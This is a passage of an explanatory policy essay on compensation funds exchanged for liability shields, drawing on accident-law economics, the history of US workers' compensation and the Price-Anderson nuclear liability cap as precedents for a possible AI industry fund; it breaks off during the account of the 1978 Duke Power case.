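# Compensation funds exchanged for protection from lawsuits: past industrial bargains and the case of AI

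## How lawsuits affect safety, and what changes when a fund replaces them

A compensation fund is a pool of money for people who suffer a particular kind of harm, such as an injury at work or the loss of a house to wildfire. Several dangerous industries in the United States have paid into such funds, or made large payments to governments, in return for some protection from lawsuits. Employers have had such an arrangement since 1911, nuclear power companies since 1957, vaccine makers since 1986 and California's electric utilities since 2019. Cigarette companies negotiated theirs with the states in 1997 and 1998.

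Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed or pledged funds of their own. The industry has also sought protection from lawsuits, so far mostly as a separate matter. Whether to trade an AI fund for immunity depends a good deal on how lawsuits affect safety and how much of that effect a fund can reproduce.

### What liability does

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. An injured person who wins a lawsuit receives money, called damages, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the injury. Most lawyers and judges treat compensation as the main purpose and deterrence as a by-product. The economist Steven Shavell, whose work supplies most of the theory used here, argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) that the real contribution of lawsuits must be deterrence, because private and social insurance could compensate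 victims about as well.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. American studies that Shavell collects suggest that legal and other dispute costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, while the running costs of accident insurance are sometimes below 10% of what victims receive. Much of a fund's appeal comes from this difference. A fund can offer no-fault compensation (payment without proof that anyone was careless), which avoids most of the argument over who did what.

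Lawsuits deter carelessness more in some activities than in others. About half of American litigation over accidental injury concerns cars, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field. Drivers already fear injury and criminal charges, so the prospect of a lawsuit may do little to make them more careful. Where that is so, replacing lawsuits with a fund would save money with little loss of safety.

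Courts use two main rules to decide who pays. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than the "due care" a court thinks proper. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell illustrates both with an accident that does 100 of damage. Its probability is 15% with no precautions, 10% with moderate precautions that cost 3, and 8% with high precautions that cost 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society even though high care is safer. A strictly liable company bears these totals and therefore chooses moderate care. Under negligence, with due care set at the moderate level, the company expects to pay 15 if it takes no precautions and 3 if it takes moderate care, so it makes the same choice.

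Negligence and strict liability create different incentives to take precautions that courts cannot see. A court can establish a driver's speed but would struggle to establish how often the driver checked the mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver no reason to check it. Strict liability does, because the driver pays for a crash whether or not they were careful. In practice, negligence is the dominant rule. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

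### The forms a shield takes

"Liability shield" here means any legal rule or agreement that bars, caps or narrows the claims that injured people or governments can bring against a company. The main forms are these:

- Exclusive remedy: the compensation scheme is the only recourse, so the injured person cannot also sue.
- Liability cap: a ceiling on the total a company must pay for an accident, whatever the harm.
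- Release: a promise in a settlement not to pursue stated claims. It binds only those who agree to it or whom they lawfully represent.
- Preemption: federal law displaces state law, including rights to sue.
- Safe harbour: a company gains protection from liability by meeting stated conditions, such as audits or disclosures.

Different forms of legal protection affect safety in different ways. A release of claims over past conduct comes too late to affect the care a company took, while a release of future claims can affect everything it does next. The effect of preemption depends on what federal law puts in place of the state rules, which may be a strict regulator or very little. A safe harbour resembles a negligence standard that lawmakers write in advance, and it likewise does little to encourage precautions that the standard leaves out. Weil and Arnold (2025) raise this problem in comments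 on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a state-commissioned study of advanced AI. They warn that protection in return for light measures such as transparency and outside verification would greatly reduce companies' incentive to take any precaution that the rules do not expressly require.

### A model of spending on care

The standard economic model reduces the company's problem to one choice. Let x be what it spends on care in a year, and let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each further dollar. If an accident does harm D and the company must pay for all of it, the company's expected cost is

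x + p(x)D

Society's cost is the same sum, so a company that minimises its own cost also minimises society's. It spends on care until one more dollar would save only a dollar of expected damages. The model assumes that the company weighs losses by their probability and is not especially averse to large ones. It also leaves out reputation, regulators and the damage an accident does to the company itself.

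A legal shield and a shortage of money both lower the amount a company stands to pay for an accident. In the model, the company spends x on safety, and an accident causing harm D has probability p(x). If the law caps liability at C and the company has assets A, the company minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the smallest of D, C and A. Harm above L falls on someone else, and within the model the company has no financial reason to prevent it.

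Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million a year, so the precaution is worth having. Whether a company buys it depends on the terms the company faces, both under strict liability and when it pays into a fund instead.

| What the company faces | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Does it spend the $30 million? |
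|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| A $1 billion liability cap | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| No cap, but assets of only $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| A flat levy of $200 million, with no lawsuits | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | No |
| Premiums that reflect half of its own expected losses | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

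A flat levy is a contribution that does not change with the payer's own safety record. Even if a company pays as much under the levy as a careless company would pay on average under full liability, it has no reason to spend money on precautions. The incentive to take care depends on how much a company's payment falls when it becomes safer, so a small fund that ties contributions to safety can encourage much more care than a large one financed by a flat levy.

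The size of a cap matters too. Since the precaution removes one percentage point of risk, it pays for itself whenever the company stands to lose more than $3 billion. A $5 billion cap would not change this decision. But it would leave the company with no financial reason to take a $70 million precaution with the same effect, even though that precaution would still be worthwhile for society.

### Companies that cannot pay

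The company with $2 billion is judgment-proof, meaning it could owe more in damages than it can pay, and the excess has no effect on its decisions. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on running it safely, because it can lose at most $100 million.

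The case against caps is weaker when the cap exceeds a company's assets, because an uninsured company could not have paid more than its assets anyway. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes setting the cap for AI developers well above what they could pay themselves and requiring insurance to cover the difference. In the example, a $5 billion cap with compulsory insurance, at premiums that fully reflect risk, would make the precaution worth $50 million a year to the company with $2 billion, compared with $20 million under uncapped liability without insurance. A cap can therefore leave a company with a stronger incentive to take care, provided that the company is actually insured and its premium falls when it takes more care.

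A negligence rule also reduces the problem, as Shavell shows, because a company that takes due care isn't liable at all, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. If courts treat the $30 million precaution as due care, the company with $2 billion expects to pay $40 million a year in damages without it and nothing with it, so it buys the precaution, which it would refuse under strict liability. The company with the $1 billion cap refuses under either rule, because it expects to pay only $20 million a year in damages without the precaution.

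### When an insurer or a fund pays

Careless parties seldom pay damages themselves. According to figures Shavell cites, liability insurers supply over 90% of the money that accident victims receive through the courts. Lawsuits therefore already affect these parties largely through insurance premiums, so replacing lawsuits with a fund changes less than it seems to. Liability insurance and a fund both create moral hazard, which means that parties take less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

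An insurer can encourage a business to be careful by charging more for carelessness, but only if it can observe the carelessness. Shavell imagines a business with a 5% chance of a $1 million liability for fire, which extinguishers would cut to 1%. An insurer can check for extinguishers and take $40,000 off the premium, so the business buys them if they cost less than that. It is much harder to check whether staff handle flammable materials carefully, so the insurer gives no discount for careful handling, and a fully insured business gains nothing from it. Voluntary policies therefore tend to cover only part of the loss and leave the business to bear the rest.

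Compulsory full insurance means a company no longer risks its own assets when it causes harm. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken incentives when they cannot. In the 1986 model, a fully insured company takes no care at all if its insurer cannot observe its care, whereas an uninsured company would take some care to protect its own assets.

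One substitute for direct observation is experience rating, which sets a company's premium by its own past claims, but it works only if accidents are frequent enough to produce claims. In the worked example, a company has about an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident if it doesn't take the precaution and about a 90% chance if it does, so ten years without an accident is weak evidence that a company takes it. For rare disasters, a fund must inspect its members, model their risk, or charge a retrospective premium, which members of an industry pool owe only after an accident.

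A fund need not weaken safety, because companies can be charged more than victims receive. In one of Shavell's examples, a company would need to face a bill of $2 million for a child's death to take proper care, while parents would choose to buy only $10,000 of insurance, to cover the funeral. Damages of $10,000 and a fine of $1.99 million would pay for the funeral and still cost the company $2 million. Similarly, a fund could pay victims on a modest fixed scale and still charge companies the full cost of the danger they create.

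A fund that charges each company its expected harm every year could even do better than the courts. A company that cannot pay for a disaster can often afford such a charge, which is why Shavell lists these charges, known as corrective taxes, among the answers to the judgment-proof problem. The company with $2 billion would owe $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, which would restore the full $100 million incentive.

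Setting a charge before any harm occurs requires someone to know the risk in advance, so Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical. They prefer liability because it applies after harm occurs. They add that insurance premiums would stop tracking risk accurately if companies were not liable for the harm they cause. That objection applies most strongly to insurance against lawsuits that nobody can bring. A no-fault fund still pays claims and can base its charges on them, but only for the kinds of harm it covers.

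### Care and activity

Care is how safely a company does something, and activity is how much of it the company does. The distinction comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), which illustrates it with taxis. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so fares leave out the cost to pedestrians and people take more rides than they would if fares included it. Under strict liability, drivers take the same care but add the expected cost of accidents to the fare, so people take fewer rides.

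A levy on each unit sold has the same effect on activity. If the company in the worked example sells 100 million units a year, a levy of $2 a unit raises $200 million. Prices rise, sales fall, and fewer accidents happen as a result. But the levy gives the company no reason to take the precaution, since it is $2 a unit either way. A fixed yearly payment that depends on neither sales nor safety adds nothing to the cost of one more unit, so it changes neither price nor output unless it drives the company out of business. Caps on damages lower both the price of a dangerous product and the reward for making it safer, and Shavell concludes that they lead to too little care and too much activity.

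### Five questions for each bargain

The same questions apply to employers, nuclear operators, vaccine makers, cigarette companies and utilities.

1. Who paid? The company that signs the cheque may recover the money from its customers, and a charge that customers bear works mainly on activity.

2. Which claims did the bargain bar? A shield against injured workers may leave other victims free to sue, and a settlement with governments may leave individuals free to. Whatever remains open still gives a reason for care.

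3. Did the payment vary with the payer's own safety record? In the worked example this separates the levy that buys no safety from the premium that buys the precaution.

4. What other pressure for safety remained? Regulation is the obvious candidate. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares it with liability on four points: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would in fact sue, and what each system costs to run. Customers can exert pressure as well, but only if they can tell one company's risk from another's. Diners who know merely that restaurants in general cause some food poisoning will not pay extra at the clean one.

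5. What did anyone measure afterwards? A fall in total accidents could come from more care or from less activity, so a count of accidents per worker, per dose or per unit of electricity is worth more than a total. Even a falling rate needs a comparison with what would have happened without the bargain, since new technology and new regulations arrive in the same years.

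## Workers' compensation in the United States since 1911

Workers' compensation is the oldest of the five bargains. A person hurt at work receives medical care and part of their lost wages without having to prove that anyone was careless, and in return cannot sue the employer. The system covered nearly 150 million American jobs in 2023 and paid out $64.1 billion, according to *Workers' Compensation*, an annual survey from the National Academy of Social Insurance (Murphy and Welch, 2026). The states run most of the system, so its details vary.

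### What injured workers could recover before 1911

Under the older system, an injured worker had to prove negligence. Employers owed their workers due care, which meant hiring competent colleagues, enforcing sensible rules, keeping the workplace and equipment safe and warning of dangers. A worker who proved a breach was entitled, in theory, to all lost earnings and medical costs, plus a sum for pain and suffering. But the employer could still escape payment through any of three defences, which Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, illustrate:

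- Assumption of risk: the worker knew the danger and accepted it with the job. A steeplejack who fell from a steeple would probably have recovered nothing.
- Fellow servant: a colleague caused the accident. A miner hurt in a roof fall had no claim on the company if a workmate had propped the roof badly.
- Contributory negligence: the worker was careless too. A motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall would have had no claim.

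Few cases reached a verdict. In Minnesota, 89% of fatal cases ended without going to court. A final decision could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the defendant. Fishback and Kantor pooled seven samples from the early 1900s and found that about 43% of bereaved families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families who received nothing, was 56% of one year's earnings.

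Another chapter of their book, *Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor 2000), considers one death under both systems. In 1916 slate fell from the roof of an entryway in a Virginia coal mine and killed Jim Hurd. The company had a duty to keep the entryway safe, so its lawyers feared they would lose in court. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and the family settled for $2,500. If the slate had fallen in Hurd's own work area because a colleague had failed to prop the roof, the company could have used the fellow servant defence and paid nothing.

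Under Virginia's law as of 1919, the cause of the death would not have mattered. The family would have received $100 for the funeral and half of Hurd's weekly wage, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks. Discounted at 5%, the total would have been worth at most about $2,700 at the time of the death, little more than the settlement. Families with a strong case therefore gained little from the new law, and those who would have had a weak case or none gained the most.

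### The exchange and its supporters

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation laws. The laws covered injuries that arose "out of and in the course of" employment. They typically paid up to two-thirds of the worker's wage, subject to a weekly maximum, after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. They paid nothing for pain and suffering. Most states excluded farm workers, domestic servants and very small firms.

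Employers wanted the change partly because their legal position was already getting worse. Juries had made some large awards, and state legislatures had begun to take away the three defences. Employers also disliked that insurers passed on only 25% to 40% of liability premiums to injured workers and spent the rest on litigation and administration or kept it as profit.

Unions had first tried to abolish the three defences and keep the right to sue. Even where they succeeded, they were still unhappy that workers received so little money and that many received none, so they came to support workers' compensation.

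Insurers stood to gain a market from workers' compensation laws. They had sold little accident insurance to individual workers because they could not tell which ones were careful. Aetna would insure a physician's accidental death for up to $10,000 but set limits as low as $250 for coal miners. Selling to employers made this problem easier to manage, so insurers supported the laws as long as the state did not sell the insurance itself. They opposed state-run insurance but failed to stop it in several states. Four states (North Dakota, Ohio, Washington and Wyoming) still require most employers to buy from a state fund.

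### The Supreme Court's terms

New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law, passed in 1910, because it made employers pay without fault. The state amended its constitution and passed a new law in 1913. In September 1914 Jacob White, a night watchman guarding tools at a railway construction site, died in an accident at work. A state commission awarded his widow compensation. The railway challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in *New York Central Railroad Company v. White* (1917).

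The Court considered the bargain from both sides, because the employer's exemption from lawsuits was an essential part of the scheme. Workers gave up the chance of full damages in return for moderate compensation in every ordinary case, while employers gave up their defences in return for a limit on what they owed. The Court doubted that a state could abolish the right to sue without a "reasonably just substitute", though it did not decide the point. It added that it might reject a scale of payment that was too low, but it did not say how low payments could be, because nobody in the case had complained about the amounts.

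New York's law also gave employers immunity only if they bought insurance or proved that they could pay claims themselves. The railway, whose payroll was about $50 million a year, deposited $300,000 in securities and $30,000 in cash. If an employer failed to secure payment, an injured worker could sue, and the employer could not use any of the three defences. This reduced the problem of judgment-proof companies, which have too little money to pay the claims against them.

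The law set no safety standards. The Court responded to this criticism by saying that prevention was presumably a matter for other laws. Congress did not pass a general workplace safety law until 1970.

### Who gained and who paid

Payments to injured workers and their families rose sharply. The figures below come from Fishback and Kantor's *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000) and their chapter on the older system.

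| Measure | Under negligence | Under workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved families who received nothing | About 43% across seven samples | 2.9% in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut (1915) |
| Expected payment for a death | About half a year's earnings | About 2 to 8 years' earnings in most states |
| Wisconsin employers' payments per $100 of payroll | About $0.25 (1906) | $0.82 (1913) |
| One Virginia coal company's payments per $100 of payroll | $0.97 (1916–18) | $1.70 (1919–23) |

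Under New Jersey's 1911 law, which many states copied, a widow with two children received a death benefit of 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. If he had earned the national average of $14.83 a week, she received $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Discounted at 5% a year, the benefit was worth $1,840, or about two and a half years' earnings. For injuries of every kind, an insurer could expect to pay $8.81 a year for each worker on that wage, or 1.19% of annual earnings.

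Most employers therefore stood to pay more for an accident than before, even though workers could no longer sue. In the model of care set out earlier, a company's care depends on how much it stands to pay for an accident.

Employers then recovered much of the money by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years in coal mining, lumber and the unionised building trades, allowing for product prices and skill levels. Coal miners' hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected accident benefit. Employers paid about 1.7 cents in insurance premiums to provide that cent, so the miners in effect paid the whole cost. Lumber workers' pay fell by between 0.7 and 1.0 cents for each extra cent of expected benefit, and wages in the building trades did not fall.

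Unions seem to explain the difference. In the same statistical model, the reduction for coal miners was 2.7 cents where none belonged to the union and 0.4 cents where all did. The gap disappears in one alternative version of the model but returns when the data end before the First World War distorted union membership.

Workers who paid for their own benefits may still have been better off, because they had previously struggled to buy accident insurance. Families in states with higher benefits kept less money in reserve. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a worker who moved from Virginia to Maryland in 1918, when only Maryland had a compensation law, could have cut yearly saving by 18% to 25% of the average.

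The fall in wages also matters for safety. Before workers' compensation, employers had to pay more to attract workers to dangerous jobs, which gave them a reason to reduce the danger. Ehrenberg (1985), in *Workers' Compensation, Wages, and the Risk of Injury*, analyzes what happens when compensation replaces some of that extra pay. Suppose wages had fully reflected the danger. If premiums then track each employer's injuries perfectly, one incentive replaces the other and injuries do not change. If premiums track injuries only loosely, employers spend less on prevention than before. Compensation makes work safer when wages had not fully reflected the danger and premiums track injuries closely.

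### How an injury record becomes a premium

In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which collects the industry's data, calculates an "experience modification factor" for each employer above a certain size. *ABCs of Experience Rating* (NCCI 2021) explains the calculation.

1. The insurer starts with a rate for each type of work. In NCCI's example, a roofing company pays $63.17 for every $100 of roofers' wages and $0.75 for every $100 of clerical wages. With payrolls of $200,000 and $70,000, the standard premium is $126,865.

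2. NCCI takes the company's claims from three past years, leaving out the most recent policy because its claims are still developing.

3. It splits each claim in two. The first $18,000 is the "primary" loss and anything above that is the "excess" loss. It ignores the part of a very large claim above a state limit, which is $250,000 in the example.

4. It compares these losses with what an average employer with the same payroll in the same types of work would have had.

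5. The insurer multiplies the standard premium by the resulting factor. A factor of 1.25 raises the roofing company's premium to $158,581.

The comparison in the fourth step uses this formula:

factor = [Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B] / (E + B)

Ap and Ae are the company's actual primary and excess losses. E is its total expected losses, and Ee is the excess part. W is the weight on the company's own excess losses, and B, the ballast, is a fixed amount that keeps the factor close to 1.

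In NCCI's example, a company has expected losses of $176,190, of which $120,018 are excess. Its actual losses are $68,584 primary and $31,985 excess. With W at 0.14 and B at $47,400, the factor is $223,677 divided by $223,590, or 1.00. The company's primary losses were higher than expected and its excess losses were lower, and in the formula the two differences almost cancel out.

The same formula shows how much one more injury adds to a company's premiums. Suppose this company's standard premium is $100,000 a year. An extra $5,000 claim raises the factor by 0.022, which adds about $2,240 a year for the three years the claim stays on the record, or about $6,700 in all. An extra $100,000 claim raises the factor by 0.132 and adds about $39,600 over the same period. The company therefore pays more than the full cost of the small injury but only about 40% of the cost of the large one.

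NCCI deliberately weights claims this way because the number of accidents predicts future costs better than the severity of any one accident, which depends partly on luck. As a result, experience rating rewards employers much more for preventing frequent injuries than for preventing rare disasters.

Small firms face little of this incentive. A small firm may go years without a claim and then have one that costs many times all the premiums it has ever paid, so the formula gives little weight to its record. In NCCI's example, the ballast equals 27% of expected losses. It is only 6% for an employer with expected losses of about $12.1 million, based on the 2026 ballast values in *Missouri Advisory Loss Costs and Rating Values Filing* (Mattei, Santos and colleagues, 2025).

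The smallest firms are not rated on their own injury records. Since July 2026, a Missouri employer has generally needed $10,000 of premium over two years to qualify for such a rating. At the national average cost of $0.98 per $100 of payroll, that requires a payroll of about $510,000 a year. A firm below the threshold pays the average rate for its type of work, even if it has few injuries.

The largest employers' premiums, by contrast, depend almost entirely on their own claims records, and many of these employers skip insurance and pay claims themselves. Self-insured employers paid about a quarter of all benefits in 2023.

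The factor can also affect a company's sales, since some customers use it to screen contractors. In November 2025 NCOIL (2025), an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance, published a model law that would stop customers from barring a bidder solely because of its rating.

### Deaths in factories and coal mines

The best evidence on the original laws concerns deaths, which are harder to hide than injuries. In one of several studies that Fishback and Kantor review, the economist James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened in workplaces. After allowing for safety regulations, he found that death rates fell where states adopted workers' compensation. The economist David Buffum reproduced this result, but he found smaller effects in other versions of the model and could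 not rule out that the true effect was zero.

In coal mining, by contrast, Fishback found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% increase in the death rate. The comparison covered 23 coal states between 1903 and 1930 and allowed for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days that mines were open. Buffum, using a slightly different sample, found an increase of 19%.

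Fishback and Kantor attribute the contrast to who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty miners, who worked alone or in pairs deep underground. Mining companies paid by the ton, so a miner earned more by loading coal before propping the roof. If the roof fell and injured him, he would probably have received nothing under the old system because of contributory negligence, but workers' compensation covered him anyway. It was cheaper for the companies to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors to prevent the falls.

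This is moral hazard among the victims. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings. Their argument holds only if the miners judged the danger correctly and put nobody else at risk.

These studies do not isolate the effect of losing the right to sue. In the same years, many states passed employers' liability laws, which kept lawsuits and made them easier to win. Those laws were also associated with fewer deaths from machinery and more deaths in coal mines. Buffum found that railway accidents fell after a 1906 federal law weakened employers' defences, and interstate railway workers still rely on lawsuits. Safety seems to have responded to how much employers had to pay, whether through a court or a compensation scheme. Early workers' compensation replaced weak liability with larger and more certain payments, so it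 is a poor guide to what happens when a fund replaces strong liability.

### Evidence from the modern system

The best-known estimate for later decades comes from Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*. They combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation to examine how death rates varied with compensation benefits. They estimate that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Every state had had a compensation law since 1948, so they extrapolated from differences in benefits and could not compare places with and without the system. Their estimate is also limited evidence of what would happen if workers regained the right to sue.

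Non-fatal injuries show a different pattern. Most modern studies find that reported injuries rise when benefits rise. A worker may take less care to avoid a sprain than to avoid death, and higher benefits also give workers more reason to report minor injuries. Employers may concentrate on preventing deaths because each death costs them much more than a non-fatal injury.

If experience rating works, higher benefits should raise injuries less in large firms, which pay for more of their own claims. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, the economist John Ruser tested this with data on 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. The prediction held for injuries as a whole, but the evidence was weaker for injuries serious enough to cause lost workdays. Firm size is also an imperfect measure of experience rating, because large firms differ from small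 ones in other ways, such as having safety staff.

### Injuries that employers do not report

An employer can also lower its premium by reporting fewer injuries. It can pay small medical bills privately, discourage workers from filing, contest claims or press injured people to return early. Ehrenberg points out that experience rating rewards an employer for challenging claims and shortening absences even if the workplace gets no safer.

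In the worked example, a $5,000 injury adds $6,700 to the company's premiums, so the company saves $1,700 by paying the bill itself instead of reporting the injury. To reduce this incentive, most states that use NCCI's formula count only 30% of a claim that involves medical care but no lost wages. That lowers the added premium to about $2,000 and makes reporting the injury cheaper. The discount does not apply once a worker claims lost wages.

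A fall in claims is therefore weak evidence that work has become safer, and Ruser's result could partly reflect large firms reporting fewer injuries or contesting more claims. This objection applies much less to the evidence on deaths.

### Claims outside the bargain

The protection from lawsuits covers only the employer. A worker who loses a hand in a defective press can collect compensation and also sue its manufacturer, so equipment makers kept their full incentive to design safe machines. These suits can be very large. Much of the asbestos litigation came from workers who could not sue their employers and sued the manufacturers instead.

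Most states also allow a lawsuit when an employer injures a worker deliberately, and some allow one when the employer knew that an injury was almost certain. A worker injured through an employer's ordinary carelessness, or in many states even gross carelessness, can claim only workers' compensation from the employer.

Texas lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. Those who do lose their protection from lawsuits, and an injured worker can sue them for negligence without facing the three traditional defences. New York imposed a similar penalty in 1914 on employers who failed to secure payment of compensation, but Texas employers may choose to accept it.

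The original laws were poorly suited to disease because legislators had written them for accidents. According to Fishback's history of the system, California began to cover occupational disease in 1915, 23 states covered at least some diseases by 1939, and every state did so by the 1980s. Experience rating still works poorly for illnesses that take decades to appear, because a premium based on three recent years of claims cannot include the cost of a cancer that an employer's workers will develop in twenty years.

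### The decline in benefits

Benefits were about 0.6% of covered wages through the 1950s. They rose to 1.9% in 1992, after states had raised their weekly maximums and medical costs had climbed. They then fell to 1.17% in 1997 and 0.80% in 2017, according to *Workers Compensation Coverage Increases But Benefits Decline Nationally* (National Academy of Social Insurance 2019). Based on Murphy and Welch's totals, they were a little under 0.60% in 2023.

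Employers' costs fell more slowly, from just over $1.50 per $100 of wages in 1997 to $0.98 in 2023. Benefits therefore fell from nearly 80% of employers' costs to about 60%. The comparison is rough, because premiums paid in one year also cover benefits due in later years. But insurers have been doing well, with claims and expenses equal to 86% of premiums in 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Safer work explains part of the decline. According to Fishback's history, the rate of workplace injury and illness fell 32% between 1972 and about the end of the century, although the number of cases that led to lost working days stayed roughly constant. NCCI cited fewer claims for lost working time when it recommended lower insurance rates in Florida for 2026.

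It is harder to say how much of the decline comes from less generous rules. Murphy and Welch warn that their data cannot show whether benefits are adequate. The figures leave out wages lost during waiting periods and other losses that workers bear themselves. State legislatures can cut benefits without giving back the right to sue, and the Supreme Court's remarks in 1917 set no definite minimum for benefits.

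## The cap on nuclear accident liability since 1957

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay the public after a reactor accident and makes the industry arrange the money in advance. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for premiums to be based on each company's past claims, so the scheme relies on private insurance and, since 1975, on a promise by every owner of a large reactor to contribute after an accident anywhere in the country.

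### Why companies asked for a cap

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per accident. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

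The commission and the industry were both confident that no such accident would happen. But industry representatives told Congress that they would have to withdraw from nuclear power unless it limited their liability, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The threat was especially plausible for reactor makers. A utility could put a plant in a separate company with few other assets, which would be unable to pay a claim for billions of dollars. But the reactor makers General Electric and Westinghouse had large businesses outside nuclear power that they could lose in a single lawsuit.

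Congress capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Owners had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. An owner paid the government $30 a year for this promise for each thousand kilowatts of heat output, or $90,000 a year for a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. The fee depended on the reactor's size, not on how safely the owner ran it. The owner would have paid the public nothing from its own funds after an accident.

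In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's by requiring owners to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after an accident. By 1978, a $560 million accident would have cost the owners of 63 reactors $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. Each new reactor reduced the government's share by another $5 million, and that share reached zero for large reactors in 1982. Congress later raised the contributions and let the liability cap rise with them.

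### Where the money would come from

Each nuclear site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally through retrospective premiums, up to about $158 million per reactor. The calculation below uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

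| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion |
| Total before the surcharge | | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the premiums, if claims and legal costs exceed that total | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Limit on the industry's liability | | $16.26 billion |

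The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, gave the same figures in July 2025. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the 95 reactors are 94 operating ones and San Onofre 1, a closed Californian reactor that still belongs to the pool. There were still 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The maximum premium rises with inflation every five years, most recently in 2023.

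Reactor owners supply most of the money, so the fund shrinks when reactors close and leave the pool. Thirteen American reactors shut between 2013 and 2022. At today's rate, they would have added about $2.1 billion to the fund.

The pool would also take more than six years to collect in full, because an owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the NRC ask Congress to advance money and repay it with interest from later premiums. The NRC can also pay on behalf of an owner that defaults and take a claim on that owner's plant and revenues. These powers make the promised $158 million per reactor more dependable than an ordinary claim against a company that may be insolvent.

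Congress decides how to compensate harm above the limit. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president has 90 days to propose a plan for full compensation. The statute commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary, but does not specify a source of funds. Congress could tax reactor owners, who might then pay more than the cap. An owner deciding how much to spend on safety could hardly predict such a tax, which might fall on careful and careless owners alike.

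### How victims would claim

Under Price-Anderson, injured people still sue in court and must still prove that the accident caused their loss. The coverage includes the cost of a precautionary evacuation, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

The Act channels the cost of these claims to the reactor's owner. The owner's insurance and the industry pool pay even if the company that designed the reactor or supplied a part was at fault. Victims do not have to work out which company was to blame, but channelling removes a reason for suppliers to be careful. Under workers' compensation, by contrast, an injured worker can still sue the maker of a defective machine.

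Since 1966 the law has also required owners to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which the statute calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". An owner cannot then argue that it took due care or that the victim was careless. Nor can it argue that the victim sued too late, if the victim did so within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The result is close to strict liability. Congress chose to require waivers rather than create a federal liability rule because waivers interfered less with state law.

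Some radiation injuries may take decades to appear, a problem that the original workers' compensation laws handled badly. Under Price-Anderson, if claims may exceed the liability limit, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of that limit without a court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest must set aside money for illnesses discovered later.

### The Supreme Court's decision in 1978

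An environmental group, a labour organisation and forty people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap. A federal district court struck it down. In the court's view, the amount available bore no rational relation to the possible losses, victims received nothing in exchange for the limit, and the Act encouraged carelessness. The court also thought it unfair to make victims bear the losses from a technology that benefits everyone.

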